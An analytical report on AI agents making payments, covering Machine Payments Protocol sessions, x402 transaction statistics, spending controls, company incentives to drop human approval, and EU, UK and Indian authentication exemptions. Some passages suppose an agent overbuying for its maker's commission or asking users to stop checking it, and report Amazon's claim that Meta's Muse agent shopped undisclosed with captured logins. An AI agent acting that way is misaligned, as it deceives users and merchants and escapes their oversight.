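The payments company Stripe and the payment blockchain Tempo launched the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) in March 2026. It handles single purchases much as x402 does. For continuous use, it offers sessions, which can avoid recording each payment separately. Tempo's *MPP Sessions* compares a session to a petrol pump that reserves an amount on a card and charges for the fuel at the end.

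Suppose a data service charges an AI agent one cent per request. The agent deposits $5 in escrow, where the blockchain holds it until the session ends. With the first request the agent signs a voucher for $0.01, with the second a voucher for $0.02, and so on. Each voucher replaces the one before. After 300 requests the seller submits the last voucher and collects $3, and the other $2 goes back to the agent's wallet. The blockchain records two transactions instead of 300.

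The seller can claim only what the agent has signed for, up to the amount of the deposit. If the seller stops delivering, the agent can stop signing, so it risks losing only about a cent. A shopper who pays $100 for shoes that never arrive could lose the full $100.

Payments in a session don't have to be tiny. Stripe's *MPP* sets a minimum of one cent for payments in stablecoins such as USDC and 50 cents for card payments.

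### How much of the activity is real

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis has counted more than 138 million agent payments on Base. FintecDaily reports over 165 million across all blockchains, and says 87% of the payments Chainalysis counted were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents. Visa's figures, which come from the data firm Artemis, exclude payments identified as tests or artificial trading. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted every x402 payment they could identify on Base over 280 days.

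| Count | Payments | Total value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FintecDaily, x402 on all blockchains, to September 2026 | over 165 million | over $50 million | about 30 cents |
| Ling and colleagues, x402 on Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Visa, x402 after exclusions, to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Visa, MPP after exclusions, first weeks to April 2026 | 115,000 | $25,000 | 22 cents |

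Cryptopolitan put the average x402 transfer on 17 August 2026 at just under 4 cents, down from tens of cents in late 2025. A few large payments pull such averages up. Bitquery put the median for agent and other x402-style payments on Base that month at 0.6 cents.

Most payments on Base don't appear to be purchases from independent sellers. Ling and colleagues traced where each wallet's money came from and where it went. In 21% of payments, a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a completely closed loop. Another 64% passed between linked wallets. One operator put about $416,000 through 31.6 million payments and sent 98% of it back to the wallet that supplied it.

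Faking activity costs little because facilitators pay the network fees, and it can raise a service's place in public rankings, which sort services by number of payments. Ling and colleagues estimate that all 136.7 million payments cost about $356,000 in fees. The largest sustained fall in payments began on 1 January 2026, the day the biggest facilitator started charging, but some of the busiest operators also wound down that month.

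Some of the linked wallets may belong to platforms that keep accounts for real customers. Ling and colleagues therefore give only a range for independent spending, from the $188,000 that reached sellers in Coinbase's public catalogue to the $20.3 million that could not be proved fictitious.

The number of active payers is just as uncertain. On Base, it fell from 175,234 wallets in October 2025 to 14,581 in January 2026, while each wallet made far more payments. More recently, x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026) identified 5,620 buyers on Base over 30 days, who paid known sellers $32,900, or about $6 each. Both totals are minimums because they leave out sales the site couldn't match to a listed seller. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day* found that 446 addresses made 87% of the agent payments it tracks, and that about half of all payers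 had paid only once. A wallet isn't necessarily an agent, because one owner can run thousands of wallets and the ledger doesn't record whether an AI system controls them.

The case against requiring human approval for one-cent payments does not depend on the number of payments. But independent buyers have so far spent little through such payments, so these payment counts are poor evidence that companies are losing much business by requiring approval.

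### Why earlier micropayments failed

Engineers built or proposed several micropayment systems in the 1990s. In MilliCent, from the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, customers bought tokens in bulk and spent them in fractions of a cent. The cryptographers Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir published PayWord in 1996. In PayWord, the customer signs once and then releases a chain of numbers, each worth a small fixed amount, and the seller cashes them in together. An MPP session works in much the same way. Techdirt's *Error 402* calls the older payment-bundling systems cumbersome and little used.

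In *The Mental Accounting Barrier to Micropayments* (1996), the computer scientist Nick Szabo argued that better technology wouldn't help micropayments much because the customer still had to decide whether each purchase was worth the money. In *Micropayments and Mental Transaction Costs* (1999), he assumed that the payment system itself cost nothing and argued that a buyer would still have to predict what else they might need the money for, judge the quality of something they hadn't seen, and compare it with the alternatives. If an item is cheap enough, making that decision takes more effort than the item is worth.

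Szabo used the electricity bill as an example. A household could work out which appliances give it the least benefit for the power they use, but the money saved isn't worth the mental effort. He believed the same reluctance to make such calculations explained why customers preferred flat monthly fees for telephone and internet service.

Nusinoff, who runs a micropayments business, objects in *Nick Szabo Was Wrong* that people cite failures that had little to do with micropayments, such as DigiCash, an early digital money company. The objection is fair, but Szabo's argument depends on the buyer's time and would stand even if DigiCash had succeeded.

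### Whether agents remove the obstacle

Szabo doubted that "intelligent agents" would solve the problem. Someone other than the customer programs the agent, so the customer can't easily tell whose interests it serves. Customers also struggle to explain what they want. He thought software could check payments against a limit but, for most products, couldn't judge whether a person would value the purchase.

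Today's agents remove much of the work of deciding what to buy. If a person approved 500 one-cent requests, and each approval took about 17 cents' worth of their time, they would use $83 worth of time to buy $5 worth of data. Spending two minutes setting a $5 budget instead would use $1 worth of time. It is also easier to tell an agent which price data to buy than which songs or articles. An agent writing a report on a token needs the token's price, and every request costs the same. Szabo himself made an exception for standard goods sold at a fixed price per unit, because the buyer can judge them from the total.

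But it also costs money for an agent to decide what to buy. FintecDaily estimates that one question to an AI model may cost two cents, so an agent that consulted a model before every one-cent request would spend twice as much on deciding as on buying. This is Szabo's problem again, with a machine making the decision instead of a customer. The agent would do better to follow a simple rule, such as buying each price once and reusing it for an hour.

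Szabo's worry about whose interests the agent serves is harder to answer. If an agent's maker earned a commission from a data seller, the agent might buy 5,000 prices when 50 would be enough, and no customer would read 5,000 entries to find out. The customer could still compare the report's total cost with that of similar reports.

Flat fees haven't gone away either. CoinGecko calls its pay-per-request service experimental and recommends a subscription for production systems.

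### What can replace approval

A principal can limit the total, the speed or both, and leave the individual payments alone.

| Control | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaid balance | The agent's wallet holds $50 and can't refill itself | The agent can waste all $50 within minutes |
| Session budget | The agent deposits $5 with one seller | An agent with ten sessions can spend $50 |
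| Rate limit | The wallet pays out no more than $1 an hour | Slow waste, and it also blocks useful bursts |
| Alert | The principal gets a message when spending reaches $25 | Anything the agent spends before the principal responds |

Suppose a fault makes an agent repeat a one-cent request ten times a second. It would use up a $50 balance in 8 minutes and 20 seconds, after making 5,000 payments. A person who spent 20 seconds checking each payment would need almost 28 hours to check them all.

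The alert at $25 goes out after 250 seconds. If the principal needs two minutes to see it and stop the agent, the agent spends another $12, leaving $13. A principal in a half-hour meeting loses the full $50. No single payment would look odd to them, but they could notice the speed, since an agent that normally spends $1 a day would have spent that much in 10 seconds.

Software can react to fast spending sooner than a person can. With the $1-an-hour limit, the wallet stops paying after 10 seconds each hour, so the $50 lasts about two days even if the fault continues. If an alert goes out when the agent reaches the limit, the principal can finish the meeting before responding. A wallet that automatically refills from a bank account has no real balance limit, so at 10 cents a second the agent would spend $8,640 a day.

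Payments at nearly this speed already happen. Bitquery found a wallet on Base that had made about three payments a second for 52 days, all to the same address. The 13.2 million payments averaged about 0.7 cents, which comes to roughly $92,000. (The same owner may control both addresses, in which case nobody has lost anything.)

Limits on total spending don't stop small overcharges, which Szabo called "salami frauds". A seller that charges 1.1 cents for a one-cent request gains $5 over 5,000 requests, and a customer reading only the total would probably miss it. A wallet could catch this easily, because the server sends its price before each payment and the wallet can refuse anything above one cent.

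### Whether the exception stays small

Checks are easier to justify for larger payments. The 17-cent check pays for itself if it prevents a complete loss in about one in six payments of $1, or one in 60 payments of $10. A principal can therefore consistently let an agent buy data without asking and still want to approve the purchase of a pair of shoes.

The technology does not limit payments to small amounts, however. The signing method that x402 uses also carries ordinary payments, and in August Bitquery found that it handled shop purchases averaging about $32 and one transfer of $10 million. Card companies, meanwhile, are moving toward smaller payments. Adebayo (2026), in *AI agents are learning to spend money. Who will handle the payments?*, reports that Mastercard launched a service in June for payments between agents, including payments of fractions of a cent. Visa expects card systems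 and stablecoin systems to keep converging. A company that has built wallets and budgets for penny payments could use the same software for larger ones, which makes human approval easier to drop.

Chainalysis data seem to show a shift to larger payments. Payments above $1 rose from about 49% of the value moved through x402 in 2025 to roughly 95% by early 2026, according to crypto.news. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* reads the trend as a sign that people increasingly fund these wallets for practical, higher-stakes uses and not just experiments. Yet Ling and colleagues classed 54% of the value on Base as fictitious, so much of that shift may not involve real purchases. The average transfer had also fallen by August, which is evidence against a shift to larger payments. The ledger doesn't record whether a person approved the larger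 payments.

These figures do show why counting transactions can mislead. If agents make millions of one-cent purchases, the first premise of the competition argument can be true of nearly all transactions even though most of the money moves in payments large enough for a person to check.

At least one product, Base MCP, required the user to confirm every x402 payment, even the smallest, according to CryptoSlate. The tool launched in May 2026 and connects agents to wallets. CryptoSlate considers this requirement sensible for large transfers but unworkable for micropayments.

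An exception for tiny payments could most easily grow to cover larger ones through a badly designed budget. A $50 budget for data with no cap on each payment also permits a single $50 purchase. If there is a cap on each payment but no budget, a seller can bill a $500 service as 50,000 one-cent requests. Confining the exception therefore takes both limits. The EU's exemption of low-value payments from strong customer authentication (SCA) similarly restricts how many exempt payments a payer can make in a row. Wallet companies could show whether the limits hold by publishing each year the largest payment their agents can make without approval under the default settings.

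## Who gains from removing approval, and who resists

A wallet company's default settings depend partly on how it earns money. A company that takes a commission loses income whenever a user gives up at the approval screen. One that earns only from subscriptions loses almost nothing when that happens, but a bad purchase may drive a subscriber away.

### How each side earns or loses

Suppose an agent's users make 1,000 purchases of $100 when they must approve each one, and 1,100 when they don't have to. Without approval, six more purchases go wrong, and the issuing bank refunds them in full. The table uses invented figures.

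| Party | Earns per purchase | Effect of dropping approval |
|---|---|---|
| Card network | $0.15 | Gains $15 |
| Issuing bank | $2 | Earns $200 more in fees but refunds $600, so loses $400 |
| Shop, before any commission | $10 | Gains $1,000 |
| AI company with a 4% commission | $4 | Gains $400 |
| AI company without a commission | Nothing | No change |
| Buyers | Nothing | Save about $167 worth of time |

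Only the bank loses here, and it doesn't design the approval screen. If the AI company had to pay the refunds, its $400 gain would become a $200 loss.

The shop gains $1,000 only if the extra 100 sales are new. If those customers would have bought from its own website anyway, it gains nothing. A 4% commission would also cut its profit on each sale from $10 to $6. Because the agent does the browsing, the shop has less chance to recommend other products or sell advertising. This is true even when a person approves the purchase, so some shops have a reason to keep agents out whatever the approval rules are.

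### From Instant Checkout to ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI's first shopping product, Instant Checkout, depended on a commission. It launched in September 2025 and let American users buy from some online shops without leaving ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) described it as a step towards earning money from 700 million weekly users, many of whom paid nothing, and a possible threat to Google's search advertising.

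OpenAI charged merchants 4% of each sale made through Instant Checkout, its ChatGPT shopping feature. In *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop*, Ortutay and Sweet (2026) report that merchants found this too expensive and that the process was prone to errors. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* reports that in early March 2026, Shopify's president said only around a dozen merchants on its platform were selling through AI tools. OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout that month. In a statement quoted by The Keyword, it said the first version lacked flexibility and that merchants would use their own checkouts instead.

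Buyers may not have liked Instant Checkout much either. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) reports that under 1% of users went on to buy, against an industry average of 3% to 4%, but gives no source for the figures. Users completed these purchases themselves, so the failure is weak evidence about whether they want to keep approval. It is better evidence of merchants' power, because a checkout is of little use if few merchants accept it.

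On 10 June 2026, Visa announced a partnership to connect its payment network to ChatGPT. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* reports that the companies aimed to let agents eventually complete purchases without the user checking out each time. Users would be able to set spending caps, restrict merchants and require approval. The companies also hoped to support business invoices and coding agents that buy their own computing services. They gave no launch date or prices, and The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* called the system "more promise than product".

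ChatGPT Wallet, built with Visa, Mastercard and American Express, followed on 13 November. It is open only to adults in the US who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro, and it works through "dots", OpenAI's always-on agents. OpenAI takes no cut of purchases for now, as Constantin notes, so merchants avoid the fee that put them off Instant Checkout. They also keep control of prices, returns and their relationships with customers, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026).

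OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promotes the product as the first wallet that both hides card details from agents and requires a security check for every purchase. But Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, quotes the company as expecting users to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" over time. Instead of passing a security check for each purchase, users would approve purchases in advance through a mandate that sets spending limits, categories or time periods, with added safeguards such as biometric checks.

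### After a thousand approvals

Ortutay and Sweet report that Visa expects people to approve most agents' purchases at first. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, has described how users might later stop doing so. He asked his audience to imagine approving purchases a thousand times, until the agent asks, "Do you want me to just not check?"

For small purchases, a careful user could reasonably let an agent buy without approval. If 0.3% of an agent's purchases were bad, it would have only about a 5% chance of making 1,000 purchases without a bad one, so a clean record of that length is good evidence that the rate is lower. With reviewers as good as Yan's participants, checking a $40 purchase is worthwhile only if at least 0.7% of purchases are bad.

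The same record would be much weaker evidence about $20,000 invoices, where checking can be worth its cost even at an error rate of 0.04%. An agent with that error rate would complete 1,000 payments without a mistake about two-thirds of the time.

A clean record is also worthless if the user tapped "approve" without reading. Such a user will rarely reject anything, so their history may look better than a careful user's. Before asking its question, a wallet could check how often the user had opened the order details, or how many of the purchases they later returned.

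The company also decides when the agent asks for permission to buy without approval. A household that makes 40 purchases a month would take just over two years to reach a thousand purchases, but a company that earns a commission would make more money if the agent asked after the first 20. The company could also have the agent ask for permission to buy everything, even if the user's history justified permission only for detergent.

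### Companies that block agents

Some large companies block outside agents entirely, even when the customer has approved the purchase. This kind of resistance differs from an approval screen, but it often still leaves the customer to press the pay button.

Companies usually say they block agents to protect customers. This explanation is more credible if they would admit an agent that removed the danger, and if they place similar limits on their own agents.

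**Amazon** blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, from shopping on its site in September 2026, soon after Meta launched it. Amazon complained that Muse captured customers' login details and shopped without disclosing that it was an agent, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Meta had said it kept login details in secure storage that the AI couldn't see. An undisclosed agent with a customer's password is a security problem whichever company is right about Muse's design.

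But Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from Muse entirely. A company concerned only about disclosure could have asked Meta to identify the agent. Agents that ignore sponsored listings also threaten Amazon's advertising income, which was $68 billion in the previous year, about a tenth of its revenue. Amazon is trying to block agents from Google and OpenAI too, even though it announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Amazon may be holding out for better terms.

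**United Airlines** restricted outside agents on 11 November, two days before ChatGPT Wallet launched. The company's *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) warns that agents could expose passwords, make unintended purchases or spend customers' air miles. It also points out that a person must confirm at check-in that their bags contain no banned items, such as explosives.

The check-in rule is a good reason to keep agents out of check-in, but the ban also covers booking, where requiring the passenger's approval would prevent most unintended purchases. *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) reports that United can cancel any booking that breaks the new rules, so a passenger might lose a flight even after carefully approving it. It also reports that the chief executive, Scott Kirby, wants to avoid a new intermediary between United and its customers. *United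 Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (Schlappig, 2026) is sceptical of the official reason and warns that the wording could also cover tools that search for flights bookable with miles. The evidence for a commercial motive is stronger here than in Amazon's case because Kirby has reportedly stated it.

**Banks and brokerages** have a stronger claim to be protecting customers, because an agent inside an account might be able to move someone's savings. *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase blocks outside agents from acting for retail customers, and that Citigroup and Bank of America have imposed similar limits. Charles Schwab, a brokerage, blocks agents that log in with a client's credentials. It lets AI models connect through a channel it controls, and some clients trade that way, but it doesn't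 let the models move money.

Schwab also limits its own assistant, Charley. InternetUA's *Необхідні обмеження. Банки США блокують ШІ-агентам доступ до фінансових рахунків клієнтів* (2026) reports that Charley will start with information and administrative tasks and won't trade. This is fairly good evidence that Schwab is sincerely concerned about risk. The company also has a business to protect, since fear of Muse sent its shares down more than 6% in one session. Banks have mixed motives too, because they often have to refund bad payments.

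A company's motive for blocking AI agents affects how long the block is likely to last. If Amazon is mainly protecting its advertising, an AI company could gain access by sharing revenue, and its agents might then shop there without being any safer. A block based on the risk of theft should last until someone reduces that risk. Blocks that happen to preserve human approval therefore protect it less than they appear to, particularly in retail.

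Some shops block agents by accident, because the systems they have spent years building to detect bots can mistake a legitimate agent for an attacker. Constantin reports that OpenAI has published a guide to letting its agents through firewalls and is working with four fraud-prevention companies, including Forter and Riskified. Human approval gives a shop some evidence that a real customer wants the order, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep the approval step while it is still trying to get its agents accepted.

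### What customers seem to want

In *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?* (Forestell, 2026), Visa reports on a survey of 2,065 American adults that it commissioned in May 2026. Only 23% trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, but 61% did if Visa secured the transaction. Visa sells that service, and the question was about trust, not approval. Someone may trust Visa to refund a fraudulent payment and still want to approve a purchase before it is made.

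Other evidence suggests that demand is low. Only about one in ten people in the survey cited by Shimizu and colleagues would let an agent make purchases on its own. According to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*, completing a purchase was the least common use of AI tools in March 2026 among people in the US, UK and Canada who regularly use them to answer questions.

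Schwab sees a particular agent try to log in about 30 to 50 times a week. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, takes the small number of blocked logins as a sign that few clients want to hand their finances to an agent. But the figure probably understates interest, because people tend to stop trying something that doesn't work and Schwab can count only the agents it detects.

This evidence measures willingness before most people have used a shopping agent. Forestell expects customers to want reliable purchases with approval before they give agents more freedom, and programmers did give Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. A better survey would ask people who had used an agent for several months to choose between approving each purchase, setting a limit and not using an agent at all.

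### Whether competition is removing approval

So far, companies are using approval as a selling point while preparing to make it optional. OpenAI needs merchants, banks and customers to trust it, and a security check helps it earn that trust. Sherri Haymond, a Mastercard executive, said in the launch announcement that an agent's purchase should "strengthen, not bypass, the trust built into payments". Steele adds that customers have heard many stories about AI models making things up and about security breaches involving OpenAI's own models.

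Most of the evidence that human approval is disappearing consists of plans. In September, Forestell wrote that the vast majority of agent payment products still kept a person involved, though he said more autonomous trials were quickly gaining momentum. But Walmart's customers can already choose a spending limit instead of approving each order, and the brokerage Robinhood has let outside agents trade and make card purchases without a person approving each transaction since its announcement in May.

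These examples support the claim that companies see an advantage in dropping approval, but they are weaker evidence that rivals must follow. OpenAI launched its wallet with a check on every purchase six months after Robinhood's announcement and a month after Walmart's, though neither company competes very directly with OpenAI. A closer test would come if Meta or Google offered a general shopping agent without per-purchase approval and OpenAI kept its check. If OpenAI then lost customers or dropped the check within a few months, the evidence that rivals must follow would be much stronger.

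Changes in OpenAI's fees would also help show whether revenue motivates it to relax approval. While it takes no commission, it gains little directly from each extra sale and loses little if a few buyers drop out at the approval screen. If it started charging a commission, each abandoned purchase would cost it money. If it then soon relaxed approval with no evidence that errors had fallen, that would suggest the commission was the reason.

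Businesses may drop approval before households do. Forestell expects companies to adopt agent payments faster at first, because they already know their suppliers and have rules for buying from them. A company could also save more, since an accounts department may approve thousands of invoices a month while a household approves a few dozen orders.

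## How payment authentication rules acquired exemptions

Since September 2019, the EU's rule on strong customer authentication (SCA) has required people to confirm most of their electronic payments. Shops lose sales when buyers give up at the confirmation step, and banks have to pay for the technology, so both have reasons to want the rule loosened. Its history is evidence of whether those who gain from weakening an approval rule can do so.

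The test is imperfect because even without SCA, a buyer usually still chooses to make each payment, for example by tapping a card on a reader without entering a PIN. An agent with a mandate can pay without the buyer taking any such step.

### What the rule requires

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets technical standards for banks and other payment providers. A payer must supply at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The check produces a code that works only once.

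For online payments, the provider must show the payer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. This is called dynamic linking. If a buyer confirms €100 to a shoe shop and the shop then charges €101, the code is invalid. SCA for an online purchase therefore comes close to per-transaction approval, but it doesn't cover the goods, so a buyer can pass the check and still get the wrong shoes.

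### The exemptions

A provider may skip the check for several classes of payment.

| Exemption | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Contactless | Up to €50 per payment, and no more than €150 in total or five payments in a row since the last check |
| Low-value online | Up to €30 per payment, and no more than €100 or five payments in a row since the last check |
| Trusted payee | The payer has put the payee on a list held by their bank |
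| Recurring | The same amount to the same payee, with SCA for the first payment |
| Corporate | A business uses a payment system closed to consumers, which regulators accept as at least equally secure |
| Risk analysis | Up to €100, €250 or €500, depending on the provider's fraud rate |

One smaller exemption covers fares and parking fees at unattended machines, and another covers transfers between accounts that one owner holds at the same bank. The second might help an agent that moves a company's spare cash between such accounts.

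For contactless and low-value payments, the provider can count either the total amount spent or the number of payments. If an agent pays one cent at a time, a provider that counts the amount could let through 10,000 payments before they add up to €100, while one that counts payments would ask for a check after about five cents.

The trusted payee exemption works like an allowlist. The payer needs strong customer authentication (SCA) to add a supermarket to the list, but the bank may then skip SCA for payments of any amount to that supermarket. The recurring and corporate exemptions have no maximum amount either.

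Under the risk-analysis exemption, a provider with less fraud may skip the check on larger payments. These are the limits for cards:

| Largest payment without SCA | Highest fraud rate allowed | Average fraud on a payment of that size |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 13 cents |
| €250 | 0.06% | 15 cents |
| €500 | 0.01% | 5 cents |

A provider's fraud rate is the value of its fraudulent online payments over 90 days divided by the value of all its online payments in that period, including those that had a check. A provider with a rate of 0.05% can skip SCA on card payments up to €250. If its rate rises to 0.08% and stays there for two quarters, it must go back to checking payments between €100 and €250. It can use the exemption for those payments again once its rate has been low enough for a quarter. Each payment must also pass automatic screening for warning signs, such as unusual spending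 or an abnormal location.

The averages in the last column range from 5 to 15 cents, while a 20-second check takes 17 cents' worth of the buyer's time. At these limits, a check would therefore cost the buyer more than the average fraud it could prevent. The comparison is rough because fraud may be more common on payments without a check than the provider's overall rate suggests.

Providers don't have to use these exemptions. If the customer's bank doesn't require SCA, the customer generally bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment, unless the customer committed the fraud. Payment companies therefore have a financial reason to keep checking risky payments.

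### Payments that the merchant starts

The law firm Freshfields (2026) notes that SCA applies when the user initiates an electronic payment. It doesn't cover payments the merchant initiates, such as a gym's monthly fee, because the customer isn't there to supply a fingerprint when the gym collects the money. A customer who joined online will normally have passed SCA when signing up.

These payments are less restricted than exempt ones. A cloud-computing company can charge a different amount every month, which the recurring exemption wouldn't allow. The SCA rules don't cap the amount or make the right to charge depend on anyone's fraud rate. The customer's main protection is the right to a refund if a charge is unexpectedly large. A company that wants to avoid SCA therefore has a reason to present a payment as one the merchant started, even if the customer asked for it.

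### Who asked for the exemptions, and for more time

The European Banking Authority (EBA) drafted the standards, and the Commission adopted them (European Commission, 2017). The EBA's first draft, in August 2016, had no risk-analysis exemption and set the low-value limit at €10. Online shops and payment companies objected that checking so many purchases would drive customers away. After receiving 224 responses, the EBA added the risk-analysis exemption and the one for unattended machines, and raised the low-value limit to €30. The Commission later added the corporate exemption.

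Industry therefore won large changes before the rule applied to anyone. But companies could use the biggest, the risk-analysis exemption, only if they kept fraud low.

Companies also won more time. In June 2019, three months before the start date, the EBA let national regulators delay enforcement for online card payments because many shops weren't ready. The EBA later set a deadline of 31 December 2020. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) first gave companies until March 2021. It then moved the date to September 2021, citing the pandemic, and to March 2022, to limit disruption for shops and customers. Enforcement for British online shops then began, two and a half years after the original start date.

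### Britain's contactless limit

Britain's limit on contactless card payments has risen at every change since 2007.

| Date | Limit per payment | Who made the change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | £10 | Card industry | Launch of contactless cards |
| 2010 to 2015 | £15, then £20, then £30 | Card industry | Wider use |
| April 2020 | £45 | Card industry, with retailers' support | Less contact with keypads during the pandemic |
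| October 2021 | £100 | Treasury and FCA, then the industry | Changed shopping habits |
| March 2026 | No fixed limit | FCA | Growth and flexibility |

The limit rose tenfold between 2007 and 2021, while consumer prices rose by roughly 40%. The card industry set the limit itself until SCA applied, so the early increases didn't loosen any law. The £45 limit also stayed within the legal maximum. The increase to £100 was the first that required a change in the rules, which the UK could make because it had left the EU.

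The latest change began in January 2025, when the FCA suggested removing the contactless payment limits after the prime minister had asked regulators for ways to boost growth, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Proposes Letting PSPs Set Contactless Payment Limits*. Linklaters (2025) explains that the FCA then proposed a different test, letting a provider skip SCA on a contactless payment if it identifies the risk as low. The FCA thought the extra freedom would encourage companies to improve their fraud prevention, Lewis Silkin (2025) reports. Customers kept their right to a refund if someone used a stolen card.

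The change ended the £100 cap and the requirement to enter a PIN after £300 or five taps, according to Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped*. Banks didn't immediately raise their limits. Phone wallets could already exceed the old cap. A phone that checks its owner's face or fingerprint can satisfy SCA, as Linklaters points out, so these payments don't need the exemption.

The FCA can still object if a bank's judgement proves poor. In guidance described by Lewis Silkin (2026), it warns that payments could stop qualifying for the exemption if fraud rises significantly. This gives the regulator more discretion than the EU's table of fraud rates does.

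### India's limit on recurring payments

India has required a second authentication step for online card payments since 2009, which made automatic subscriptions difficult. In 2019 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, responded to industry requests by allowing recurring card payments that required this step only at registration and on the first payment. Later payments did not need it if they were small enough.

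| From | Largest recurring payment without a new check | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | ₹2,000 (about $28) | Balancing safety with convenience |
| January 2021 | ₹5,000 | Wider use of digital payments, including during the pandemic |
| June 2022 | ₹15,000 (about $190) | Requests to cover larger bills, such as insurance and school fees |
| December 2023 | ₹100,000 (about $1,200) for mutual funds, insurance and credit card bills | Slow adoption for payments above ₹15,000 |

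The general limit rose to seven and a half times its original level in less than three years, and the limit for three kinds of payment rose to fifty times that level in just over four years. The RBI mostly cited demand as its reason, though in 2023 it also noted that the system had stabilised.

India kept other safeguards as the limit rose. The card issuer generally had to notify the customer at least 24 hours before each payment, and the customer could then stop it. The RBI also enforced the framework despite resistance. It extended the compliance deadline once, by six months, because many companies weren't ready. Many automatic payments failed when the new deadline passed in October 2021, but the RBI didn't extend it again.

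### What happened to fraud

In a joint report, the EBA (2025) and the European Central Bank (ECB) found that payments with SCA were generally less prone to fraud, especially card payments. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require SCA and shops often don't use it.

SCA probably doesn't account for all of that gap. Purchases from foreign shops differ from domestic ones in other ways, and thieves with stolen card numbers look for shops that won't ask for a fingerprint. If every country required SCA, some of those thieves would switch to other kinds of fraud and others might give up.

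| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total payment fraud | €3.5 billion | €4.2 billion |
| Bank transfer fraud | about €1.9 billion | €2.2 billion |
| Card fraud | about €1.0 billion | €1.3 billion |

Fraud remained at about 0.002% of the value of all payments in 2024, or €2 in every €100,000. But card fraud rose by 29% in a year, even though SCA was in force. The EBA and ECB report that new kinds of fraud often target exempt payments or trick people into authenticating a payment to a criminal. The exemptions therefore contribute to fraud, though the totals don't show how much of the increase they caused.

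SCA's effect on bank transfers was less clear. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from transfer fraud in 2024, mainly because scammers persuaded them to make the payments themselves. A fingerprint check does little to stop this kind of fraud, because the account holder provides the fingerprint.

The share of payments that are exempt also matters, because if an exemption covered nearly every payment, the rule would apply to very few. Providers that use exemptions must record that share, along with the fraud rate for each exemption, at least every quarter. If regulators published both figures every year, people could tell much more easily whether the share was growing and whether fraud was growing with it.

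### Industry pressure or measured risk

One reading of this history is that companies gradually weakened the rule. They asked for exemptions, higher limits and more time, and usually got them. British firms have long regarded parts of SCA as burdensome or poorly calibrated, according to Vixio's *The New UK Payments Plan Points The Way, Not The Specifics*.

On the other reading, regulators matched the checks to the risk. The risk-analysis exemption is the best evidence for this, because a provider loses it for larger payments if its fraud rate gets too high. By the September 2023 version of the EU standards, the Commission had also loosened the rules for viewing an account but not for paying from one. Every limit on exempt payments was the same as in 2018, although prices had risen by about a fifth, so the exemptions had become slightly narrower in real terms.

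India's increases fit the first reading better, since they followed requests from companies and the RBI didn't justify them by a fall in fraud. Britain's latest change fits neither reading very well. The FCA proposed it to help the economy, and the banks that were allowed to raise their limits didn't. Regulators can therefore loosen an approval rule even when the companies it restricts don't push hard for the change.

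The EU and the UK started with the same contactless rule and much the same card technology. The UK doubled its limit and then removed it, while the EU kept its limit at €50. A difference in fraud is unlikely to explain this. The UK government wanted growth, and its regulator could change the technical standards by itself. In the EU, the EBA has to draft a change, the Commission has to adopt it, and the Parliament and member states can object.

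The next few years in Britain should help show which of the two readings is right. If banks raise their contactless limits and then lower them when fraud increases, the new system will be working as the FCA intended. If fraud increases and neither the banks nor the FCA responds, the case for erosion will be much stronger.

The main requirement still applies in the EU. A provider can't use risk analysis to skip strong customer authentication (SCA) on a €600 online purchase, however low its fraud rate is.

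### Whether one authentication can cover a mandate

Dynamic linking makes it hard for a single check to cover everything an agent later buys. In the AP2 sneaker example, the user approved a maximum of $200 and the agent found a pair for $199. Under the EU's standards, an authentication code issued for $200 wouldn't be valid for a $199 charge.

A payer can authenticate a batch of online payments together, but the authentication code must match the total and the named payees. This could work for an agent that had already chosen three suppliers and knew their prices, but not for a mandate to spend up to €600 over the next month, because nobody knows the total yet.

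The agent could instead rely on an exemption for each payment. Suppose it is placing a €150 grocery order, and the law treats its payments as ones the household initiated.

| Route | Could the order go through without a new check? |
|---|---|
| Low-value | No, because it is above €30 |
| Recurring | No, because the bill changes every week |
| Trusted payee | Yes, if the household's bank offers a trusted list and the supermarket is on it |
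| Risk analysis | Yes, if the provider's fraud rate is no higher than 0.06% and nothing about the payment looks unusual |
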